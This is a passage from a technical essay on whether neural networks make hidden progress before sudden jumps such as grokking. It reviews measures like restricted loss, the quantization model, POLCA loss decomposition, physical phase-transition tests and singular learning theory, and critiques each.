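A researcher should also be able to compute the measure in advance. This isn't possible for restricted loss, because the key frequencies come from the finished network and differ between seeds. Nanda and colleagues get around this for excluded loss by computing it separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest value. This gives broadly similar curves and works at any checkpoint. It still requires knowing that networks solve this task with rotations, and it doesn't predict when the test loss will fall, which the paper describes as an open problem.

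A measure of hidden progress should change more gradually than the behaviour it accompanies, when both are measured at the same checkpoints and there is some justification for the scale. Restricted loss meets this standard, though the bend in its curve leaves some doubt.

Finally, a measure is less convincing if it is one of many that researchers tried. Suppose ten irrelevant quantities each have an independent 10% chance of drifting smoothly through the plateau. The chance that at least one does is about 65%. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the measure before looking at new runs. Restricted loss partly meets this standard. It also began falling before the test loss in the four extra networks, but its key frequencies were taken from each finished network.

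Sivasankar's experiments also show how much a small choice in how to measure can matter. He averages each neuron's activity over all inputs with the same answer, treats the averages as a wave across the possible answers, and counts how many neurons share the same strongest frequency. For multiplication, the waves are easiest to see if the answers are listed as successive powers of a single number, because multiplying two powers of that number adds their exponents.

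Sivasankar applied the measure to the same networks with the answers in that order and in ordinary numerical order. For multiplication modulo 97, the measure crossed its threshold on average about 1,750 steps before grokking with the first ordering and about 790 steps after grokking with the second. The same activations would therefore count as evidence of hidden progress under only one of the orderings. The measure crossed its threshold earlier with the first ordering in all 60 multiplication networks across three primes.

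The threshold can also be misleading. Untrained networks already score well above random noise on this measure, and they score higher in the better ordering, so that ordering starts closer to the threshold. When Sivasankar instead required an equal rise above the untrained level, the better ordering still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each prime.

### Measures that do not need the finished circuit

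Later work has looked for measures that don't require reverse-engineering the final network first. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* uses two on networks that add modulo 31. One is the share of the variation in the hidden layer's activity that depends only on the sum a + b, which researchers can compute if they know the task, even if they don't know the algorithm the network learns. The other is Kumar's refitting test, with the new output layer fitted only to the training pairs and scored on held-out pairs.

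In 20 runs of networks with one hidden layer, measurements first showed the refitted output layer reaching 90% held-out accuracy at step 6,500. The networks' own output layers reached it between steps 9,631 and 11,665. From step 4,500 to step 12,000, the share of activity that depends on the sum rose from about 0.02 to 0.12, while the training loss varied by less than 8%. The experimenters fixed the settings and this window before starting the 20 runs, so they could not have chosen the window to suit the results.

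These results support hidden progress, with limits. The training method is unusual because every step has a fixed length, as in Kumar's experiments with Muon. No run with deeper networks met the paper's combined criteria when the modulus was changed to 23 or the width was doubled. In all 30 runs with small transformers, a filtered version of the refitted layer reached 50% accuracy later than the network did, typically by 500 to 1,200 steps. The useful features therefore don't always become available to a new output layer before the network can use them.

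Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, use measures that require even less knowledge of the task. They measure how well the layers before the last one separate inputs by their correct answer. One measure, the *critical dimension*, is the smallest number of dimensions into which they can randomly project the activations and still separate the answers with flat boundaries at least half the time. A lower value means the network separates the answers more robustly.

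The experiments covered modular addition, sparse parity and the composition of permutations. Before grokking, the earlier layers improved gradually, while the last layer adjusted faster and fit the training data. This is evidence against the view that the features stay almost fixed until the moment of grokking.

The same measures gave a different result for a known case of delayed generalization in handwritten digit recognition. Chou and colleagues attribute that delay to a non-standard training setup that made the representations worse early in training. Improvement after such damage is weak evidence about how a network ordinarily acquires a skill.

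These measures apply to any classification task, so they are less tied to a particular mechanism than restricted loss is. Better separation between answers shows that the representation has become more useful, but it does not show which computation caused the improvement.

Other measures change together with the test accuracy. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) examines the shape formed by the network's representations of the numbers. If the representations lie on a circle, the shape has a hole, and a statistic called persistence measures how pronounced the hole is. In networks without attention that add modulo 197, persistence rose from about 0.08 to between 0.29 and 0.35 at grokking.

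This result may be consistent with the gradual fall of restricted loss, even though it seems to show the circle appearing suddenly. Restricted loss tests the rotation mechanism after the memorized material has been removed, while persistence is computed on the whole representation. The circle could be present earlier but hidden by noise that cleanup later removes. One could test this by filtering out the other frequencies at each checkpoint and then computing persistence.

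### A plateau on which the usual measures stay flat

The clearest counterexample to the usual measures comes from *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, in which Lin and Wang (2026) trained networks on a different task, deciding whether two numbers between 0 and 47 have the same parity. The correct answers form a checkerboard, so they computed a version of restricted loss from only the checkerboard part of the outputs. In four runs, this loss stayed at chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss. The strength of the checkerboard pattern in the last hidden layer also stayed near zero until generalization began.

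Lin and Wang then copied the training state at many points, raised or lowered the weight decay by up to 5% for 500 epochs, returned it to its original value, and recorded how much earlier or later each copy generalized. In one typical run, which reached 95% test accuracy at about epoch 9,600, changes made early in the plateau had no consistent effect. From about epoch 5,000 to 5,500, while test accuracy was still at chance, the higher they set the decay, the sooner the network generalized.

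They also compared the weights of each disturbed copy with those of the undisturbed network, taking each network's weights from when it first reached 95% accuracy. The straight line between the two sets of weights crossed a region of high test loss when the disturbance came early, but this barrier almost vanished when it came late. The choice of solution thus seems to narrow during the plateau, before the solution shows up in the usual measures.

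This shows that weight decay has begun to control how soon the network generalizes. It is evidence of internal change during a flat stretch, but not of a gradually growing checkerboard mechanism. The method also takes a lot of compute, since the typical run alone required 3,310 extra training branches.

The runs were not typical of the task, either. Lin and Wang started with 1,000, of which 177 reached 95% test accuracy by the end. They kept the 105 of these that had a long plateau and a fairly sharp rise, and analysed the first 30. Selecting for late, steep rises makes the usual measures more likely to look flat beforehand, so the result gives little evidence of how often networks generalize this way.

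## Smooth average curves made of abrupt individual events

In the readout explanation, the jump is misleading, but a smooth curve can also hide abrupt changes. The loss that developers plot during training is an average over many thousands of predictions, and it can fall steadily even if each prediction improves in one short burst.

### A hundred jumps in a straight line

Suppose a network learns 100 skills one after another, each in 1% of the training run, and each skill accounts for 1% of the total fall in loss. The loss then falls by the same amount in every 1% of the run, so the curve is a straight line.

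Now suppose there are only five skills, each of which accounts for 20% of the drop in loss, with windows of the same length spread evenly over the run. The plot shows five stairs, because the loss is flat 95% of the time and each fall is 20 times as steep as the average slope.

The smoothness of the curve depends less on the even spacing of the skills than on how many there are. If the 100 skills are learned at random times, the share learned by the middle of the run has a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points. But if one skill accounts for 20% of the drop, it causes a visible step in the curve no matter how many small skills surround it.

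The average can follow a straight line whether 100 skills all improve slowly throughout training or each is learned abruptly at evenly spaced times, so it can't show which happened. Averaging over examples hides jumps even if the plotted values aren't smoothed over time.

Psychologists have warned that an average learning curve can look gradual even when each individual learns suddenly. *Slow or sudden*, an article on learning in animals, traces this warning back to the 1930s. Smith and Ell (2015) illustrated it in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* with 50 simulated learners. Each learner went from chance to near-perfect accuracy in a single step, but at a different time, so their average accuracy rose gradually.

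### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used the same idea to reconcile two observations about language models. The average loss falls predictably, as a power law, as models and datasets grow, yet some individual abilities seem to appear suddenly. Their proposal has three parts:

- What a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, called *quanta*, such as a fact or a simple algorithm. The network either has a quantum or lacks it.
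- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns them in order of usefulness.
- The frequencies with which predictions call on the quanta follow a power law.

If each prediction needs exactly one quantum, the chance that it needs the k-th most common one is

p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

where α is a positive constant. A network that has learned the first n quanta still does badly on every prediction that needs a later one. Adding up those predictions gives a loss that exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to n^(−α).

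With α = 1, for example, the most common quantum is needed for 61% of predictions, the second for 15% and the tenth for 0.6%. A network that has learned the first 10 quanta is missing the one it needs for 5.8% of predictions, and a network that has learned the first 100 is missing it for 0.6%. Learning ten times as many quanta therefore cuts the remaining loss about tenfold.

To turn this into a curve over training steps, Michaud and colleagues also assume that the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. With α = 1, the hundredth quantum then takes 10,000 times as long to learn as the first, and the remaining loss falls with the inverse square root of the number of steps.

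"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tests its model on a task built to satisfy the model's assumptions. The task combined 500 sparse parities, each computed from 3 bits of a shared 100-bit string, and extra input bits told the network which parity to compute. The subtask frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The most common subtask made up about 35% of the examples, and the rarest appeared about once in each batch of 20,000. The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped at its own time, while the overall loss fell smoothly.

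Since these subtasks are sparse parities, the weights behind each sudden drop in the loss had probably been growing for some time, as they did in Barak's experiments. So a smooth average can hide abrupt drops on individual subtasks, and each of those drops can hide gradual change in the weights.

### Predictions that need several skills

The quantization model fits ordinary text less neatly. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size. They call these tokens *monogenic*, by analogy with traits that depend on a single gene. For most tokens, the loss dropped at several sizes, which they explain by assuming that these tokens are *polygenic*, meaning that several quanta each reduce the loss a little.

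This assumption makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Enough small steps can approximate any falling curve, so a smooth token curve can always be attributed to many quanta. A sharp token curve isn't decisive evidence for the hypothesis, because Michaud and colleagues had one run per model size. They acknowledge that some sharp drops could be noise, which averaging over several seeds would reveal. They call the idea that everything a network learns is discrete "probably our riskiest assumption", and suggest that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

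They also looked for the quanta of a small language model by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how similarly their losses would respond to changes in the weights. Many of the groups were coherent, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the quanta model predicts from the loss. The estimated uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the result agrees with the prediction but is a weak test of it.

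Even if researchers agreed on a power law, that would not settle how networks learn individual skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) describes a model in which networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. In one limit, it still seems to reproduce the scaling of the quantization model. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the discrete skills but reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the quantization model to derive a formula for how the loss depends on model size when text is limited. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quanta found by methods based on the quantization model often don't match recognizable skills, and that the model ignores how one skill can depend on another.

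### A proof, and tasks with two steps

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves that sharp transitions can add up to a smooth loss during training. It analyses a two-layer network whose target is a sum of many functions, each of which depends on a single direction of the input and has its own strength. The network learns the stronger functions first, and the waiting time for each is roughly inversely proportional to its strength. The relative width of each transition shrinks towards zero as the number of input dimensions grows.

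If the p-th function has strength 1/p, the network takes about ten times as long to learn the tenth as the first, and the total loss falls roughly as 1/t. The proof requires many functions with widely differing strengths, because otherwise the transitions would be too few or too close together to form a power law. It also assumes random inputs and functions that are hard to start learning.

How long the network takes to learn each function depends on how closely the best-aligned neuron happens to point in the right direction at the start. That neuron's alignment grows slowly at first and then faster, like the weights in the three-weight toy network, so these transitions are also compatible with hidden progress.

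In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured how much averaging widens a transition. They trained a network on 64 two-bit parities that appeared with different frequencies. The transition in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median transition for a single parity. The network generally learned the more common parities first.

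They also built tasks that need two skills. In these, the answer is 0 if two parities both equal 1, and 1 otherwise. One parity is private to the task, and the other is shared among 32 tasks. A network that has learned neither parity can't get its loss below 0.81 bits. If it has learned only the private one, it can predict the answer exactly when that parity is 0 but has to guess when it is 1, so its loss averages half a bit. In the task they highlight, the loss paused near half a bit, then fell again when the network learned the shared parity.

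This is a clean example of a polygenic task, but Minniti and colleagues didn't test natural language. They say it is unclear whether complex skills follow the same pattern, since those skills might develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines.

Chen and colleagues found something similar in the language model BERT. In a version they prevented from developing the grammatical attention pattern, the ability to use context improved in separate jumps, starting with the longest contexts, while the loss on held-out text fell smoothly.

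### Splitting the loss by example and direction

If a token needs several skills, its own loss curve may be smooth for the same reason the average is. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) therefore split the loss first by example and then by the direction in which the weights move. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to all the weights. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), has three steps.

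1. *Choose the directions.* At regular intervals during training, the researchers find the direction in which the loss has the highest curvature, meaning that its slope changes fastest, and add it to the set if it is new. They discard directions along which the average loss rose over the run, because high-curvature directions often reflect weights swinging back and forth rather than learning.
2. *Assign the changes in loss.* For each example and each direction, they multiply the distance that the weights moved by the slope of the example's loss, and add a correction for curvature. If the weights moved 0.02 along a direction and the example's loss slopes down by 3 per unit, that direction gets credit for a fall of 0.06. Adding up these credits over training gives a *projected loss* curve.
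3. *Cluster the curves.* For each direction, they drop the examples whose projected loss rose and group the others by the shape of their curves. One token can belong to different clusters for different directions.

They first applied this to a transformer with about 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. The test set had 1,250 sums, with four output digits each. Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely recovered the digit positions, because the network learns the thousands, hundreds, tens and ones digits at different times. It did not recover carrying, as in 247 + 385, where the ones digits add up to 12 and the tens digit needs an extra 1. The best cluster for carrying contained only 51% carries, compared with the 45% of tens digits and almost 50% of hundreds digits that receive a carry when the numbers are random. After splitting the loss by direction, the purest cluster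 contained 97% carries.

The second experiment used 12,600 test tokens and a transformer with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 30 directions, 26 passed the check on the average loss, and 22 of those had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The projected loss of several clusters changed suddenly at times when the ordinary loss was smooth.

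The Wikipedia result is harder to judge than the addition result, where Kangaslahti and colleagues could check each cluster against the rules of arithmetic. Nobody knows in advance which skills the Wikipedia clusters should match. The researchers described these clusters partly by using software to analyze the parts of speech in each one, and partly by reading the most typical examples.

### What the breakthrough detector finds

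Finding a cluster of carries shows that those tokens have something in common during training, but not that the network learned to carry suddenly. For that, Kangaslahti and colleagues rely on a detector. For a curve f, it returns the step t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

which is the point of greatest acceleration over a window of Δ steps, here 100. In the addition experiment, a cluster counts as having a *hidden breakthrough* if this point comes, on average over its tokens, after step 1,000, when the overall loss has levelled off.

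This detector returns a step even for a smooth curve, as does the rule that Chen and colleagues used to locate the break in BERT's curves. For a straight line with random noise in a run of 10,000 steps, that step could be anywhere and would be about 5,000 on average, so a cluster of such curves would normally count as a hidden breakthrough. A gradual change would count too. If a projected loss follows an S-shaped curve centred on step 5,000 and takes 4,400 steps to go from 10% to 90% of its fall (a relative width of about 1.6), the detector returns a step near 6,300.

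When f is a loss, the formula also wrongly marks the end of a drop instead of the start. It finds where the slope increases most, which on a falling curve is where the fall stops. On a rising curve, such as accuracy, it marks the start of the change. This makes little difference for narrow drops.

The ordinary loss clusters scored zero on this test, but they may still have had late jumps. The loss fell steeply early in the run, so its greatest acceleration came before step 1,000, and the test would have missed any smaller jump later.

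Kangaslahti and colleagues' comparisons with other ways of splitting the loss are more informative. The table's carry columns cover carries into the tens and hundreds digits.

| Way of splitting the loss | Carries in the purest cluster | Share of clustered carries that it contains | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| By example only | 51% | 77% | 0% |
| By example and single weight (the 50 largest) | 79% | 77% | 2% |
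| By example and random direction | 90% | 66% | 3% |
| By example and high-curvature direction, with the checkpoints shuffled | 86% | 70% | 30% |
| By example and high-curvature direction (POLCA) | 97% | 74% | 36% |

Random directions separate carries from other tokens almost as well as the chosen ones, so the result is little evidence that the network stores carrying in any single direction. The purest cluster is also picked from many clusterings when there are 50 directions, but from only one for the ordinary loss. However, the share of clusters with a hidden breakthrough is about 12 times as high for the chosen directions as for random ones. The detector therefore doesn't report late events in every set of curves, and the number of events depends heavily on the choice of directions.

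This could mean that high-curvature directions pick out real learning events, or that they pick out late swings of the weights. Discarding directions along which the loss rose overall doesn't rule out the second possibility, since the loss can fluctuate along a direction and still end up lower.

Filtering the tokens raises a similar doubt. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues dropped the tokens whose projected loss rose, which averaged 47% of tokens in the addition experiment and 53% in the Wikipedia experiment. They take this to mean that any one direction matters only to some tokens. But random drift would also make the projected loss rise for about half the tokens. After the filtering, all the remaining curves end lower than they began. Clustering them by shape then groups tokens whose curves happened to fall at the same time.

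Smith and Ell faced a related problem with human learners. To avoid the misleading average, they aligned each person's curve at the point where that person began a long run of at least 83% correct answers. The alignment itself creates part of the sharp rise, because the block of six trials just before that point must have a lower score. To measure this effect, they simulated 676 kinds of learner with known accuracy before and after the change, 10,000 times each, and aligned the simulated curves the same way. People in their experiments improved by 41 percentage points within a single block, and the simulations showed that essentially all of this improvement was real.

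Researchers could apply the same check to POLCA by giving it curves with the same noise but no jumps and counting the hidden breakthroughs it reports. They could also group the tokens in advance, by whether the sum requires a carry, and measure how long each group's projected loss takes to go from 10% to 90% of its fall. Studies of animal learning offer a third control. *NMDA receptor-dependent plasticity in the nucleus accumbens* uses a variation on a method by Gallistel and colleagues, which looks for changes of slope in an animal's running total of responses and tests each one for statistical significance.

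### Is the loss on one token a thresholded metric?

Accuracy can jump when a network's scores improve steadily, but a token's loss falls slowly. Suppose there are two possible answers, and let m be the network's score for the right one minus its score for the wrong one. The loss is then ln(1 + e^(−m)). If m rises steadily from −5 to 5 over a run, the loss falls from 5.0 to 0.007. The middle 80% of that fall takes about half the run, from roughly 5% to 54% of the way through. A narrow drop in a token's loss is therefore evidence that the scores themselves changed quickly.

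However, the loss can't go below zero, so the curve bends and flattens once the right answer becomes the more likely one. The acceleration in this example is greatest at m = 0, so the detector would report a breakthrough halfway through the run, although the network's scores had improved at a constant rate. The projected loss has the same weakness, because its slope shrinks towards zero as a token's loss does.

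### What a smooth average rules out

The slope of an average loss is the average of the slopes of the losses on individual tokens. If the average falls steeply, the loss on at least some tokens must be falling at least as steeply. A sudden drop in the average is therefore evidence that some individual losses dropped suddenly. A smooth average can occur whether individual losses change gradually or abruptly.

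A smooth loss curve limits how large and how closely timed sudden changes can be. If a network learned a skill worth 20% of the loss within a few steps, the curve would drop visibly, unless the loss on other tokens rose at the same time. But a skill that helps predict only one token in 10,000 can appear instantly without visibly changing the curve. If it lowers the loss on those tokens by 5, the average falls by 0.0005. On a plot that is 800 pixels high and covers losses from 2 to 10, that is a twentieth of a pixel.

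For tasks made of separate parity problems, researchers can plot each subtask on its own, and they have strong evidence that the smooth average curve hides many abrupt jumps. For language models, the evidence is mainly a minority of tokens with sharp loss curves, and clusters that seem to change abruptly, though nobody has yet tested whether those changes are just noise.

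## What a true phase transition would be, and the evidence for one

The physical definition of a phase transition comes with tests that go beyond the shape of a single training curve.

### Smooth laws and non-smooth limits

In physics, a phase transition is a point at which some average property of a system changes non-smoothly as an outside condition varies. The condition, such as temperature or volume, is the *control parameter*. The property that distinguishes the two states, such as density for water and steam, is the *order parameter*.

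The laws that govern individual molecules are smooth, so a finite system can't have a truly non-smooth point. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) compares phase transitions to the way a sum of many continuous functions can approach a discontinuous one.

Suppose that a system of size d can be in state A or state B, and that the probability of B is

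P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d·x))

where x measures how far the control parameter has passed the point at which the two states are equally likely. For any finite d, this is a smooth S-shaped curve, which rises from 10% to 90% as x moves through a range of 4.4/d. That range is 0.44 for d = 10 and 0.0044 for d = 1,000. Only in the limit of infinite d does the curve become a step.

A steep curve at one system size is therefore weak evidence of a phase transition. A curve that keeps narrowing as the system grows is better evidence, because in a *crossover* the curve may narrow for a while but stays rounded however large the system becomes.

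### First-order and continuous transitions

Phase transitions come in two main kinds. We can picture the difference with a landscape whose height at each value of the order parameter is the negative logarithm of that value's probability, so likely values lie in valleys.

In a *first-order* transition, the landscape has two separate valleys, and the transition is the point where the second becomes deeper than the first. The order parameter jumps from its value in the first valley to its value in the second. Near the transition, both states can be present at once, as when droplets form in a vapour. Physicists call this *coexistence*.

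Because a ridge separates the valleys, the system can also stay in the old state after the new one has become more favourable. Clean water can remain liquid well below its freezing point, but once it has frozen, the ice doesn't melt until it warms back to that point. This dependence on the direction of change is called *hysteresis*.

In a *continuous* transition, a single valley flattens and its lowest point begins to move. The order parameter grows from zero without a jump, although its curve has a kink. The system also fluctuates strongly near the transition. An iron magnet loses its magnetism this way when heated. A network could therefore undergo a true phase transition without a jump.

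Papers on training often merge the question of which state is favoured with the question of when a system will reach it. Supercooled water also shows the difference, because the freezing point determines which state is favoured at a given temperature but not how many minutes a particular glass will take to freeze. A training run is like the glass of water because the data, the network's size and usually the weight decay stay fixed while time passes.

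### Turning the definition into tests

A researcher can test for a true phase transition by repeating an experiment with more neurons, more training examples or longer inputs, and checking whether the transition keeps narrowing. If the horizontal axis is training time, the researcher needs to measure the width relative to the time at which the transition happens.

A shrinking relative width doesn't show that one mechanism replaced another. In the toy network with three equal weights, a smaller starting value ε lengthens the wait before the loss falls but not the fall itself, so the relative width is about 2ε. If the starting weights shrink as the input grows, as they do in many standard setups, the drop becomes a step as the input size goes to infinity, although no new mechanism appears. The same is true of the transitions in the proof by Ren and colleagues and in the parity plateau theorem.

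**Hysteresis.** To test for hysteresis, a researcher could take one network that has memorized its training data and another that has generalized, and train both on the same data with the same weight decay. Within the range of hysteresis, each network would stay in its original state for a long time. In a standard first-order transition, this time would grow exponentially with system size because the ridge between the valleys gets higher.

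In ungrokking, a network that has learned to generalize goes back to memorizing when it is trained further on too little data. Ungrokking provides part of this test. The remaining question is whether it happens at the same amount of data that the network would need to generalize if trained from scratch.

Near a first-order transition, repeated runs with the same settings may show coexistence, ending in two clusters with a gap that remains as the networks grow. Researchers need to measure the runs after they have settled, because runs that learn the same skill at different times also fall into two clusters at a fixed early step, when some have finished learning and others have not begun.

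| Kind of change | Keeps narrowing with size | Depends on direction of approach | Settled runs near the threshold form two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | no | no | no |
| Continuous transition | yes | no | no |
| First-order transition | yes | yes | yes, unless both states share one network |
| One mechanism that accelerates | can do | no | no |

### Grokking as a first-order transition

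Rubin and colleagues developed a theory in which grokking is a first-order transition. They studied networks with one hidden layer that learned a target depending on a single direction in the input. The target had a linear part and a smaller cubic part that is harder to learn. The order parameter is a neuron's overlap with the target direction. It is near 0 for a neuron that ignores the direction and near +1 or −1 for one that has specialized in it.

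They trained the networks with weight decay and added random noise until the distribution of the weights stopped changing. At that point, a known formula gives the probability of each setting of the weights, and from it they derived the landscape for a single neuron. Its shape depends on one combination of the settings:

u = n² σ_a² / (σ⁴ d N)

Here n is the number of training examples, N the number of neurons, d the number of inputs, σ² the strength of the noise and σ_a² the scale of the output weights. More data, less noise or fewer neurons increase u. In the main example, the landscape has a single valley at an overlap of 0 until u reaches about 30.2. Two more valleys, near +1 and −1, then become equally deep.

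The neurons do not all move at once. The new valleys are deep because the network still makes errors on the target. Each neuron that specializes reduces those errors, so if too many moved, the advantage of moving would disappear. Over a range of u, the old and new valleys therefore stay equally deep while a growing share of neurons specializes. Rubin and colleagues compare these neurons to droplets forming in a compressed vapour. Because specialized and unspecialized neurons coexist in the same network, repeated runs need not form two clusters.

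This also means the network's overall error has kinks but need not jump. In their version for modular addition, the mixed phase begins when the noise falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. The error falls by 30% between those points, and this gradual fall is made up of abrupt changes, as in the quantization model.

Their simulations support the theory. They varied network size 16-fold, up to 1,400 neurons, and plotted how well the networks had learned the cubic part at different noise levels. As the networks grew, the onset of learning became sharper, at a noise level of around 0.18.

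But the theory is exact only when the numbers of neurons, inputs and examples all go to infinity at particular rates. It describes the trained network at equilibrium and does not include training time. It also replaces the training set with an average over all possible inputs, so it leaves out the gap between training and held-out performance that defines grokking.

Rubin and colleagues addressed this gap in a separate experiment, training networks on 600 examples for 7 million epochs. The neurons' overlaps stayed in the old valley in networks with 2,800 neurons, but the new valleys appeared in networks with 700. The smaller networks' test loss also dropped sharply late in training. This links the predicted transition to delayed generalization, but it doesn't explain when the drop comes or how long it takes.

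### Singular learning theory

*Singular learning theory* is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many settings of the weights give the same outputs. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, based on how well each fits the data, rather than following a training path. The total probability it gives a region of settings depends on both the fit and the size of the region.

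The theory measures the size of a region with the *local learning coefficient*, λ. The volume of settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the region's minimum scales roughly as ε^λ. For a single weight v with loss v², this volume is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. Adding a second weight that has no effect on the loss leaves λ at 1/2. A lower λ means that more settings do almost equally well, so λ serves as a measure of complexity.

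Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, a different group from the one that studied BERT, use the formula

F ≈ nL + λ log n + c

where F is the *free energy* of a region, n the number of examples, L the lowest loss in the region and c a constant. The region with the lowest free energy has the most probability. With few examples, a simple solution with a higher loss can win. As n grows, the loss term grows faster than the complexity term, and the probability shifts to a more complex solution that fits better.

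They studied a small network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. The network represents each input as an arrow in a plane. In one solution, five arrows form a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, all six form a hexagon. The pentagon has a λ of 7 and a squared error of 0.06874, while the hexagon has a λ of 8.5 and a squared error of 0.04819. The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher because it fixes three more parameters, each of which adds one half.

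In their probability model, the loss is half the squared error, so the hexagon's advantage is about 0.0103 per example. If the constants c were equal, the two solutions would be equally likely when

0.0103 × n = 1.5 × log n

which happens at about 1,000 examples. The switch would not be sharp, however. The hexagon's probability would rise from 10% to 90% between roughly 750 and 1,250 examples, a relative width of about 0.7. A larger difference in λ would make the switch much narrower. The transition becomes a true discontinuity only in a limit, as in physics.

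Chen, Lau and colleagues confirmed by sampling that the main predicted transition occurs as the number of examples grows. When they trained the same kind of network in the ordinary way, the loss stayed flat and then dropped as the arrows moved from one arrangement to another. Each drop came with a rise in the estimated λ, a pattern that *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) describes as two staircases going in opposite directions.

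A Bayesian transition may underlie each sudden drop in loss during training, but this is only a hypothesis. In the Bayesian case, the number of examples changes and the learner is always fully adjusted to them. In ordinary training, the network follows one path, and it could pass through the same arrangements as the Bayesian learner simply because training slows down near each of them.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory to determine which solution is favoured for a fixed set of data. When the network reaches that solution depends on the training dynamics. In grokking, the memorizing and generalizing solutions both fit the training data almost perfectly, so the favoured solution has the lower complexity, λ. Complexity should therefore fall when a network groks, whereas it rose in the arrow experiments.

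For a two-layer network that squares its hidden signals and learns addition modulo p, they derived a general formula:

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

where K is the number of distinct neurons that the solution uses, within a limit set by p. With p = 97, each neuron adds 145 to λ, so a solution that needs fewer neurons can have a much lower λ. Their experiments also found that estimates of λ during training track the onset of generalization.

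The free-energy formula is hard to justify here because it assumes that the number of independently drawn examples grows without limit. The addition table for p = 97 has only 9,409 entries, fewer than the λ of 14,500 for a solution with 100 distinct neurons. λ is also hard to estimate. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), which examines how well the free energy can predict when small models grok, relies on a sampling method that needs careful tuning.

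### A small language model that gets worse before it gets better

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, by Noah Hong and Tao Hong, argues that an ordinary language model can reorganize suddenly during training. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to predict the next character in about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, using five random seeds. At each checkpoint, they had the model generate 30,000 characters and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

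They tracked the average length of correct words and the numbers of distinct correct and incorrect words. They also divided the output into windows of 21 words and counted the correct and incorrect words in each. From these counts they computed the *index of dispersion*, the variance divided by the mean. It equals 1 for a Poisson distribution, the pattern of rare events that occur independently. Their last measure, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is zero if the counts match a fitted Poisson distribution and grows as they depart from it.

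Hong and Hong report that these measures changed together around steps 230 to 250, while the training and validation losses stayed smooth. The average length of correct words grew from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different incorrect words peaked near step 250 and then collapsed. The dispersion of correct words briefly returned to about 1 before settling below it, and their divergence from the Poisson distribution rose sharply.

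The Hongs interpret the temporary worsening as evidence of a first-order transition. On this reading, the model had to cross a barrier of disordered output to get from a stable state in which it produced fragments to another in which it produced words.

That reading doesn't fit the loss well, because we would expect the loss to rise for a while if the model had crossed a barrier. Training doesn't minimize the number of distinct incorrect words, and that number can peak without any barrier. A model that keeps repeating "th" produces few distinct incorrect words. As it learns to combine more letters, its output becomes more varied and its error rate falls. Even if both changes are steady, the number of distinct incorrect words can rise and then fall.

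Part of the change in dispersion follows from the fixed window. If every word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the dispersion of correct words is 1 − q and that of incorrect words is q. When q rises smoothly from 0.1 to 0.9, the first falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The Hongs present the same reversal as the sign of a transition. The divergence for correct words also grows with q, so these measures are partly redundant as evidence.

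A smooth rise in q doesn't explain why the dispersion briefly returns to 1, but differences in accuracy between windows could. The dispersion is 0.6 if every window is 40% correct on average, but 1.1 if half average 30% and half average 50%.

Scoring may also have sharpened the changes. Hong and Hong cite Schaeffer and colleagues and say they avoided this by using continuous measures. But they computed those measures from generated text in a way that applied two thresholds. By default, they chose the most likely character at each step, and they marked a word wrong if a single letter was wrong.

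It is also unclear whether the changes were simultaneous. The paper places the transition at steps 230 to 250, but describes step 300 as approaching it and step 350 as within it. Growth of the correct vocabulary speeds up from about step 250 to step 400, a relative width of 0.6.

Most importantly, the Hongs trained only one size of model on one dataset, so they couldn't test whether the change narrows with size. They leave that test, and the test for hysteresis, to future work. Five runs are also too few to show whether runs near a threshold form two clusters. The Hongs credit Rubin and colleagues with demonstrating hysteresis, but the experiments in that paper trained separate networks to equilibrium at each setting, which can't reveal whether the result depends on the direction from which a setting is approached.

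### Measurements of sharpening with size

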